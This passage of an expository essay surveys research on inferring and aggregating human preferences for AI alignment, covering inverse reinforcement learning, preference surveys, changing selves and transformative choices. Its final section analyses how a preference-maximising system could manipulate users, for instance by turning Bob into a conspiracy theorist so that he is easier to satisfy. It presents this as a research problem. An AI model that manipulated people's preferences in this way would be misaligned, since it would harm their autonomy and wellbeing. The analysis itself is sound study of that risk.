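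If the bus starts going straight to her office, she stays on it in the first case and starts cycling in the second, so her behaviour after the change would show which account was right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that evidence from several environments reduces this ambiguity.

People who are still learning what suits them reveal even less about their ranking. For example, a newcomer to a town may try every restaurant and settle on the Thai one, without showing how they rank the rest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if we know only that a learner's average loss from poor choices approaches zero, we can infer their favourite option in each situation but not how they rank the others. We could infer more from the common formula, but a person could follow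 it exactly only if they already knew the value of every option.

### Separating goals from mistakes

In practice, nobody knows the right behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn a person's goals and mistakes together by looking for the simplest combination that explains their behaviour.

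They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π a complete account of what the person would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. Suppose the observer knows π perfectly. Every reward function is still possible, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Here are five explanations of a man who has just lost at chess:

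| What he wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To win | He looks two moves ahead and misses the rest |
| To lose | He plays as if he wanted to win, looking two moves ahead |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly these moves | He always does what he most wants |
| To avoid exactly these moves | He always does what he least wants |

All five predict the same move in every position, so watching more games would not help tell them apart. The fourth is the step-by-step version of the utility function that gives 1 to any future in which a person follows their habits.

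Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The last three explanations take hardly more code than a list of the man's moves in every position. They expect a realistic explanation to be longer, because it also has to specify which of his habits are mistakes and how serious each one is. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the planner.

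An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner can't avoid the risk of a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, the person might have goals under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of their argument. They conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and one could reply that complicated behaviour needs a long program anyway. If the man's brain contains goals and blind spots, describing them might be the shortest way to generate his moves. The argument might also prove too much, because a physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists every event, yet physicists still find better laws. But even if the realistic explanation is the shortest, its opposite is only slightly longer, and such a small difference is a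 poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to win or lose.

Examining a person's thought process might help us learn her preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and stays in, although Bob has been betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. If we could read her thoughts like a program, we could check whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, but we would still have to know which parts of the program represented each.

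### Adding assumptions and data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no observation could supply. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many are necessary. One could label a few examples, such as the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In the optimistic scenario, these labels would let a system start to make sense of psychology papers and novels and learn the rest from them.

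In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too hard to tell apart for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong thinks the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. A shopper who pays more for chocolate after seeing a large number behaves much like one who pays more after smelling the chocolate. Without a way to distinguish these cases, a system would treat a psychology paper as just another human action. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the examples would not determine the answer. In the comments, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A smoker's approval of quitting provides evidence that smoking alone would not, but using it still requires assuming that approval is less biased than behaviour.

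Another approach is to accept an imperfect behavioural model and ask how much harm its errors do. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have proved that in some settings a tiny error in the model can lead to an almost unlimited error in the reward. It also reports that the common formula reliably identifies the best behaviour only for people who choose the best act more often than any other. The formula would fail for a chess player who nearly always makes the same blunder.

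Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the reward from the behaviour without a behavioural model. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a certain place. The network was given only gestures, in which the arm reached towards that place without picking anything up. A second system, trained on the predicted rewards, brought the object 82 percent of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90 percent for a system trained on the true rewards. Systems that imitated the gestures made no progress. The network also worked well when the arm always reached for the wrong place, provided that the error was consistent.

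This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. Schwarzer and colleagues knew the rewards because they had programmed the tasks. They used up to 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 labelled situations for each. Nobody has even one person's true ranking of complete futures to add to such a collection. The method also assumes that the people it is used for behave like those in its examples. When the labelled situations left gaps, the network sometimes predicted high rewards for the wrong behaviour.

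### Choosing between two beginnings

Developers often train AI systems by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. They usually assume that people judge only what happens in the clips. Suppose a student compares a clip of herself studying medicine for a year, which is worth −3 to her in itself, with a clip of herself travelling, which is worth 4. She chooses the year of study because she expects her life afterwards to be worth 20, compared with only 10 after travelling. Developers who assume she judged only the clips would conclude that she likes studying more than travelling.

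*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes giving each clip the score

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(s),

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the steps in the clip, s is the state in which it ends, and V(s) is the value that the person expects to follow. The year of study scores −3 + 20 = 17 and the year of travel 4 + 10 = 14, so her choice fits her tastes. The argument for this score rests on two axioms:

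- Some reward function, which depends only on the current state and act, represents the person's ranking of lotteries over endless futures. A lottery is at least as good as another if its expected total reward is at least as high in the limit as discounting disappears.
- The person has a picture of how events will continue after a clip. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery over endless futures that begins with the first clip and continues according to this picture.

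Under these axioms, some r and V reproduce all the person's choices between clips, and any r that does so also gives their ranking of lotteries over endless futures. This holds even if the person is wrong about what happens after a clip ends. If the student is mistaken about medical careers, the mistake affects the 20 but not the −3. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and her choice depends only on the steps she saw.

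An observer can recover r if the person compares every pair of clips many times and chooses the preferred one more than half the time. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that, in the person's picture of the world, the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on how things begin. This excludes someone who thinks that the events of this century could lead to either permanent freedom or permanent tyranny. People who rank complete futures often care most about such effects. The first axiom also excludes the woman who promised to burn her father's diaries, unless the description of each state includes her promise.

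The experiments used two simulated people. Both wanted a robot on a five-by-five grid to reach the top right corner. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls, while the other thought that it could leave one side of the grid and reappear on the opposite side. They chose differently between clips, but the method recovered nearly the same reward function from each. With short clips that always ended in different states, this took about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 for each square of the grid. Learning was faster with clips that ended in the same state. The conditions favoured the method, because the simulated people made their choices using the formula that it assumes.

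The new score also works if people judge only what they see, since V can then be 0 everywhere. It can fail if they judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available step and are wrong about where steps lead. A person who thinks the robot can pass through walls would then approve of driving it into one, and the method could produce a ranking that favours hitting walls.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

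How much of a person's ranking a machine has to learn depends on what the machine is for. In a 2015 essay, Paul Christiano distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning. In narrow value learning, a machine learns a person's current goals, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In ambitious value learning, it learns what the person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after they die. An ambitious assistant might cancel the meeting because it has concluded that the person should change careers, whereas a narrow one would arrange it and perhaps point out that Tuesday is a holiday.

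Ambitious value learning requires something like a ranking of complete futures, while narrow value learning needs only a few everyday preferences. Christiano thought that narrow learning could still be very useful, because people's immediate goals include understanding their situation better and staying in control of their machines. A machine that served those goals would leave long-term decisions to people. The weakness of narrow learning is that a person may not notice when a series of reasonable tasks is leading to an outcome they would hate.

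*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to ambitious methods, including Russell's, on the grounds that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that comparisons reveal rewards only for the kinds of behaviour that people have compared, so the learned rewards may be useful for training a machine without measuring anyone's welfare.

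### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong describes his own plan in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The plan is ambitious, but it doesn't assume that a finished ranking already exists. It starts from partial preferences, which people have when they imagine a small part of the world and judge one version of it better than another. Someone going to the cinema may imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer the first, without considering anything else. Armstrong counts the judgement in the person's head as the preference, whatever they say or do. This normative assumption gets around the result about behaviour, but it also means that someone has to find out what goes on in people's heads.

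The second step combines these pieces into one utility function. By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world, but combines preferences about the kind of person one wants to be so that none is sacrificed too much. Suppose one future scores 9 and 1 on two preferences, and another scores 4 on both. If the preferences are about the world, the first future ranks higher, with a total of 10 against 8. If they are about being honest and being brave, the second ranks higher under a rule that compares each future's lowest score. People can also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing to be less envious, and these can override the defaults.

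Armstrong wants a utility function because he thinks other kinds of preference would drift as people tried to make them consistent. But different defaults would give a different function, and there would be no earlier ranking to check which was correct, as with the preferences that Shafer thinks people construct. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than a simple or elegant one, and wants it to preserve as much as possible of what the person already cares about.

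He thinks contradictory and changeable preferences are relatively easy to deal with. The harder problem is that people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. If an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, citizens may see a tyranny to resist or a bad government to vote out. The case has features of both, and their earlier judgements don't settle which features matter more.

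Such cases are common among complete futures, because most of them are unlike anything anyone has lived through. Armstrong warns against moving into futures where people's moral categories break down, because he thinks a very bad surprise is more likely there than a very good one. Suppose a strange future scores 80 on everything a person has ever judged, and a familiar one scores 70. If there is a 20 percent chance that the strange future contains something overlooked that is worth −200, and a 10 percent chance that it contains something worth 200, its expected utility is 80 − 40 + 20 = 60, so the familiar future is better. Armstrong does not object to enormous change if people's moral categories still apply to the result.

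## Whether people have such a ranking, and whether it lasts

Researchers have asked people to judge some entire lives and some catastrophes that end or nearly end humanity. The answers are the best available evidence on whether people have a ranking that others could learn.

### Judging a finished life

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi found in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001) that the way a life ends strongly affects how people rate it. In three studies, people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than one with some mildly pleasant years added. The psychologists called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable with some moderately bad years added than if it ended abruptly, which the psychologists called the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

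Someone who added up the value of each year would give the opposite ratings. Suppose a wonderful year is worth 10 and a mildly pleasant one 4. Adding five mildly pleasant years to thirty wonderful ones raises the total from 300 to 320 but lowers the average from 10 to about 9.1. Likewise, adding five moderately bad years to a terrible life makes it worse in total but better on average. So people who judge a life by its average year, or who give extra weight to its ending, would rate lives as these participants did.

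Daniel Kahneman describes one of the experiments in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Participants read about Jen, an invented woman who was very happy until she died suddenly at 30 or 60. In another version she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest. Doubling the length of her life did not change participants' ratings of it, but adding the five years lowered them substantially. Kahneman expected this drop to disappear when each participant saw both versions, but it did not.

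None of this violates the axioms, since a ranking of complete futures can place a short, splendid life above a longer one that tails off, or favour a life that improves. But suppose Jen, at 30, could either die now or live five more pleasant years. The two lives have the same first thirty years, so anyone who ranks the short life higher should want her to die now. Few people would choose that for her. If the participants wouldn't choose it either, their preference depends on whether they look back over a finished life or forward from the moment of choice.

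### How bad extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he disagreed, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

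The table gives the share who thought the gap between 80 percent and everyone was larger. The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
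| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues also asked 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction or similar disasters their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected order, 86 percent thought the gap between 80 percent of people dying and everyone dying was the larger one, even with the plain wording.

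In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, comparing gaps in utility amounts to comparing gambles. If no catastrophe has a utility of 100 and extinction has a utility of 0, someone who thinks the gap between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying is larger than the gap between 80 percent dying and extinction must give the 80 percent catastrophe less than 50. An even chance of no catastrophe or extinction is worth 50, so this person should prefer that gamble to the certain death of 80 percent. If the British answers to the plain question reflected utilities, about three-quarters of those people would take the gamble. Schubert and colleagues did not offer it, and I suspect many would have refused.

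The description of a wonderful future changes the outcomes, so a person with a fixed ranking could reasonably answer that version differently. The effect of the reminder is harder to explain, because most participants presumably already knew that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people and have a long future. The reminder may have made recovery seem more likely. Schubert and colleagues think that people neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. If they are right, the plain question measured preferences about only the first part of each future.

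Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later found contradictory answers in a survey of 185 Americans, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Of the participants, 69 percent said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 25 percent said it would be neither good nor bad. While 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, 71 percent estimated the risk this century to be lower than the level they said would make it the top priority. The last two shares add up to 134 percent, so at least a third of the participants must have given both answers.

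Expected utility theory implies that priorities should depend on how likely and how bad an outcome is. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before it deserved top priority. Answering this question lowered the median probability at which they said human extinction would deserve top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when they weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, their priorities hardly differed from the other group's. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes didn't change their priorities either. The survey questions were about government policy and included only brief descriptions, so the results don't rule out a ranking that detailed films would bring out. They do suggest that an observer can't infer such a ranking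 from people's first answers.

### Preferences made on the spot

Contradictory answers also appear when the options are simple and fully specified. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

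In one pair of bets, the safe bet had an expected value of $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but asked a higher price to sell the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.80 and the long shot for $5. If these prices reflect her preferences, she finds the safe bet as good as $3.80 and the long shot as good as $5. Since she prefers $5 to $3.80, transitivity implies that she prefers the long shot, which contradicts her choice. Later experiments traced most such reversals to people overpricing the long shot, probably because asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

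Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. A defender of rankings can reply that the student would revise one of her answers once she saw the conflict, as Savage did with his Allais choices. This reply works if careful people would all end up with the same preferences however they started. If the starting point affects where they end up, their answers don't approximate any single ranking.

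### Whether one viewer can judge two lives

Russell's films remove the problem of brief descriptions by giving the viewer all the information. Philosophers have long debated a similar idea, the full-information account of well-being. It defines what is good for a person as what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed.

David Sobel objected to such accounts in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) because some facts about a life seem available only to someone who lives it. One of his examples is an Amish person unaware of the options the wider society offers. A viewer who has already seen a film of city life can't experience that ignorance. We could erase the viewer's memory of the city before showing the Amish film and restore it afterwards. But the viewer would then be comparing two sets of memories from a viewpoint that belongs to neither life, and might find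 the simple life narrow only because they now remember the city. Sobel doubted that any single viewpoint could fairly assess both lives.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Appreciating a life takes certain traits as well as information. A timid person may need to become bolder to feel the appeal of an explorer's life, and a restless person calmer to feel the appeal of a monk's. Someone with the traits needed to appreciate every life might be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why their choice should carry authority for that person.

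Peter Railton's version of the account, published in 1986, answers part of this. His fully informed self considers what it would want its ordinary self to want, rather than choosing a life to lead itself. A viewer who has acquired a taste for opera from the films can therefore take into account that the original person hates opera. This keeps the viewer's new tastes from replacing the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the viewer has a stable preference between the two lives.

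Another reply is to accept a weaker result. We could show the films in both orders, with and without erasing memories, and count a preference only if the viewer gives the same answer each time. If the answers differ, the two lives are incomparable for that person. This fits Russell's aim of avoiding catastrophe, because nearly every viewer would reject a film of lifelong torture in either order. But the ranking would no longer be complete for very different lives, perhaps including the librarian's and the miner's. Sobel did not abandon the general approach, and *From Valuing to Value* (2017) defends the view that a person's good depends on what they care about.

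### What a preference leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors object that even a stable preference doesn't include the reason for it. They call preference a "thin" concept, because it means only that one option is better than another. Values such as honesty, beauty and health are "thick", because they also describe what they apply to. A machine that doesn't know which values produced a preference can't tell how the person would want it to treat a new case.

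For example, two daughters may both prefer to burn their father's diaries unread, one because she promised and the other because she fears what she might find. They would disagree if the promise had been to read the diaries aloud. A full ranking of futures would contain this difference because it includes that second case. So the objection is strongest against learning from a limited set of preferences, which is all any machine will have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would take up a huge amount of space and give little guidance in new situations.

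They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and finally decides. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Staying is better for freedom and moving is better for security, but the person may find no way to weigh the two. The model can then leave the preference open.

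They would replace preferences as the target for AI with norms suited to a system's role. They argue that developers already do this. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not which answer would make their own lives go best. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, respects their values as those values develop, and may refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these norms.

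A preferentist can reply that norms need a justification, and that people will negotiate according to which futures they prefer. If an assistant followed the agreed norms and this led to a future everyone hated, that would be a reason to change the norms. The first part of the ideal also matches Russell's proposal, in which the machine is uncertain about the person's preferences. The preferentist seems right about how to judge the norms, but that doesn't show that a machine should use a ranking of futures to decide how to act day to day. For example, a patient can want a doctor to follow medical ethics without wanting the doctor to estimate the patient's whole utility function.

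IEAI (2026), a research brief on value alignment, reports that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines 94 papers on value alignment. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 percent relied on maximising utility in some form. Only 9 percent based values on principles.

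The papers all cite at least one of four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, so their focus on preferences is unsurprising. The review also reports that 53 percent of the papers treat values as unchanging, but this figure is much less reliable than the one for preferences, because pairs of annotators agreed only 51 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as unchanging, compared with about 86 percent on whether it used preferences or principles. The preferences in these papers are mostly choices between two chatbot outputs. The review therefore shows that researchers rarely connect such choices to anything broader, but it is weaker evidence against ranking complete futures.

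### Preferences that change within two weeks

People's answers to moral questions can change even when little has happened to them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's children, past drinking and expected years of life gained. The main results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session.

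On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients, compared with about 35 percent for someone who guessed every time. Answers varied more when several considerations favoured each patient. Some people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others' answers seemed to vary without any pattern.

Keswani and colleagues think a machine should follow changes in a person's choices that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. But the choices alone don't distinguish the two. A person who starts to ignore a patient's drinking may have decided that considering it is unfair, or may just want to finish the survey.

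### Present and later selves

Larger changes raise a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. Suppose a teacher is offered a job at a bank. He knows that working there would gradually change what he cares about. With invented numbers, these are the values that he and his possible later selves give to the two futures:

| Who is judging | He stays a teacher | He becomes a banker |
|---|---|---|
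| His present self | 8 | 5 |
| The teacher he would become | 6 | 3 |
| The banker he would become | 2 | 10 |

If his present preferences decide, he stays a teacher. If the person he would be in each future scores that future, teaching gets 6 and banking gets 10, so he should take the banking job. He would therefore think teaching the better choice before the change and the worse one after it.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If the teacher gives equal weight to his present self and to the self who would live in each future, teaching is worth (8 + 6)/2 = 7 and banking (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5, so he should take the banking job. If his present self has more than four-sevenths of the weight, he should keep teaching.

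The average also depends on how we compare the selves' scales. Halving the banker's numbers to 1 and 5 wouldn't change any of the banker's preferences, but it would lower the average for banking to 5 and reverse the decision. We need a common unit, such as a pleasure or pain that both selves value equally, but if a person changes deeply, the two selves may share few of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that averaging treats a person as a collection of separate moments and ignores what unites them in one life.

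Letting the present self decide avoids these comparisons. The present self needn't be selfish, because a complete future includes how satisfied later selves are, and the teacher can care about that now. His score of 5 for banking may already reflect the banker's contentment. But this rule can give lasting authority to a self who is young, ill or badly informed.

### Choices whose outcome nobody can imagine

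The table also assumes that the teacher knows what his later selves would value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, people can't know this. Her examples include having a first child and the hypothetical case of becoming a vampire. People learn something from the experience that they couldn't have learned any other way, and it changes what they care about, so they can't assign a value to the outcome beforehand by imagining it.

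One reply, which Pettigrew has defended, is to treat one's own future utility as uncertain. If 70 percent of people like the teacher value banking at 10 and the rest value it at 1, its expected value to his later self is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Paul worries that someone who relies on such statistics no longer chooses from their own point of view. She suggests basing the choice on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like.

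Russell's films would remove the ignorance, but a film of parenthood vivid enough to do so might also give the viewer a parent's preferences. The viewer's answer may then reflect these new preferences rather than the earlier ones the test was meant to find.

### Machines that influence preferences

If a machine can change what people want, changing their preferences may be easier for it than satisfying the ones they have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) studies this problem mathematically, using a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the machine does.

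In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. Showing him three is therefore worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for showing him nothing. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, measured by his values at each step, will convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

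Judging everything by a person's initial preferences prevents this only if those preferences are good. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and will convert him back if he recovers. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

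Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find a weakness in each.

| Whose preferences the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person later approves |
| The person's at the start | Early mistakes can become permanent |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on them, and may still cause unwanted changes |
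| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| The person's right now, ignoring later effects | Quick forms of manipulation, such as clickbait, still pay |
| A version of the person's that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All those the person could come to have, if each favours the result at least as much as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

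The last objective would stop a system from nudging the teacher towards the bank, because his present self prefers to stay. It would also stop the system from nudging a would-be banker towards teaching if the banker would object. The numbers don't determine which changes are legitimate. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who dislikes the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many parents would approve of that influence.

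*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty for people whose preferences form while they use a system. If success is measured only by whether people get what they say they want, a system that respects their choices can score the same as one that shapes those choices to its own advantage.

A ranking of complete futures can at least express preferences about how a person's mind is changed. Bob can prefer a future in which a friend's arguments change his mind to one in which a recommendation system does, even if he ends up with the same beliefs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express such preferences. But once he is a conspiracy theorist, Bob might rank the same two futures the other way round, so someone still has to decide which of his rankings to use. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help one another acceptably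 without a theory of how to do it, and they are cautiously optimistic that machines could too.
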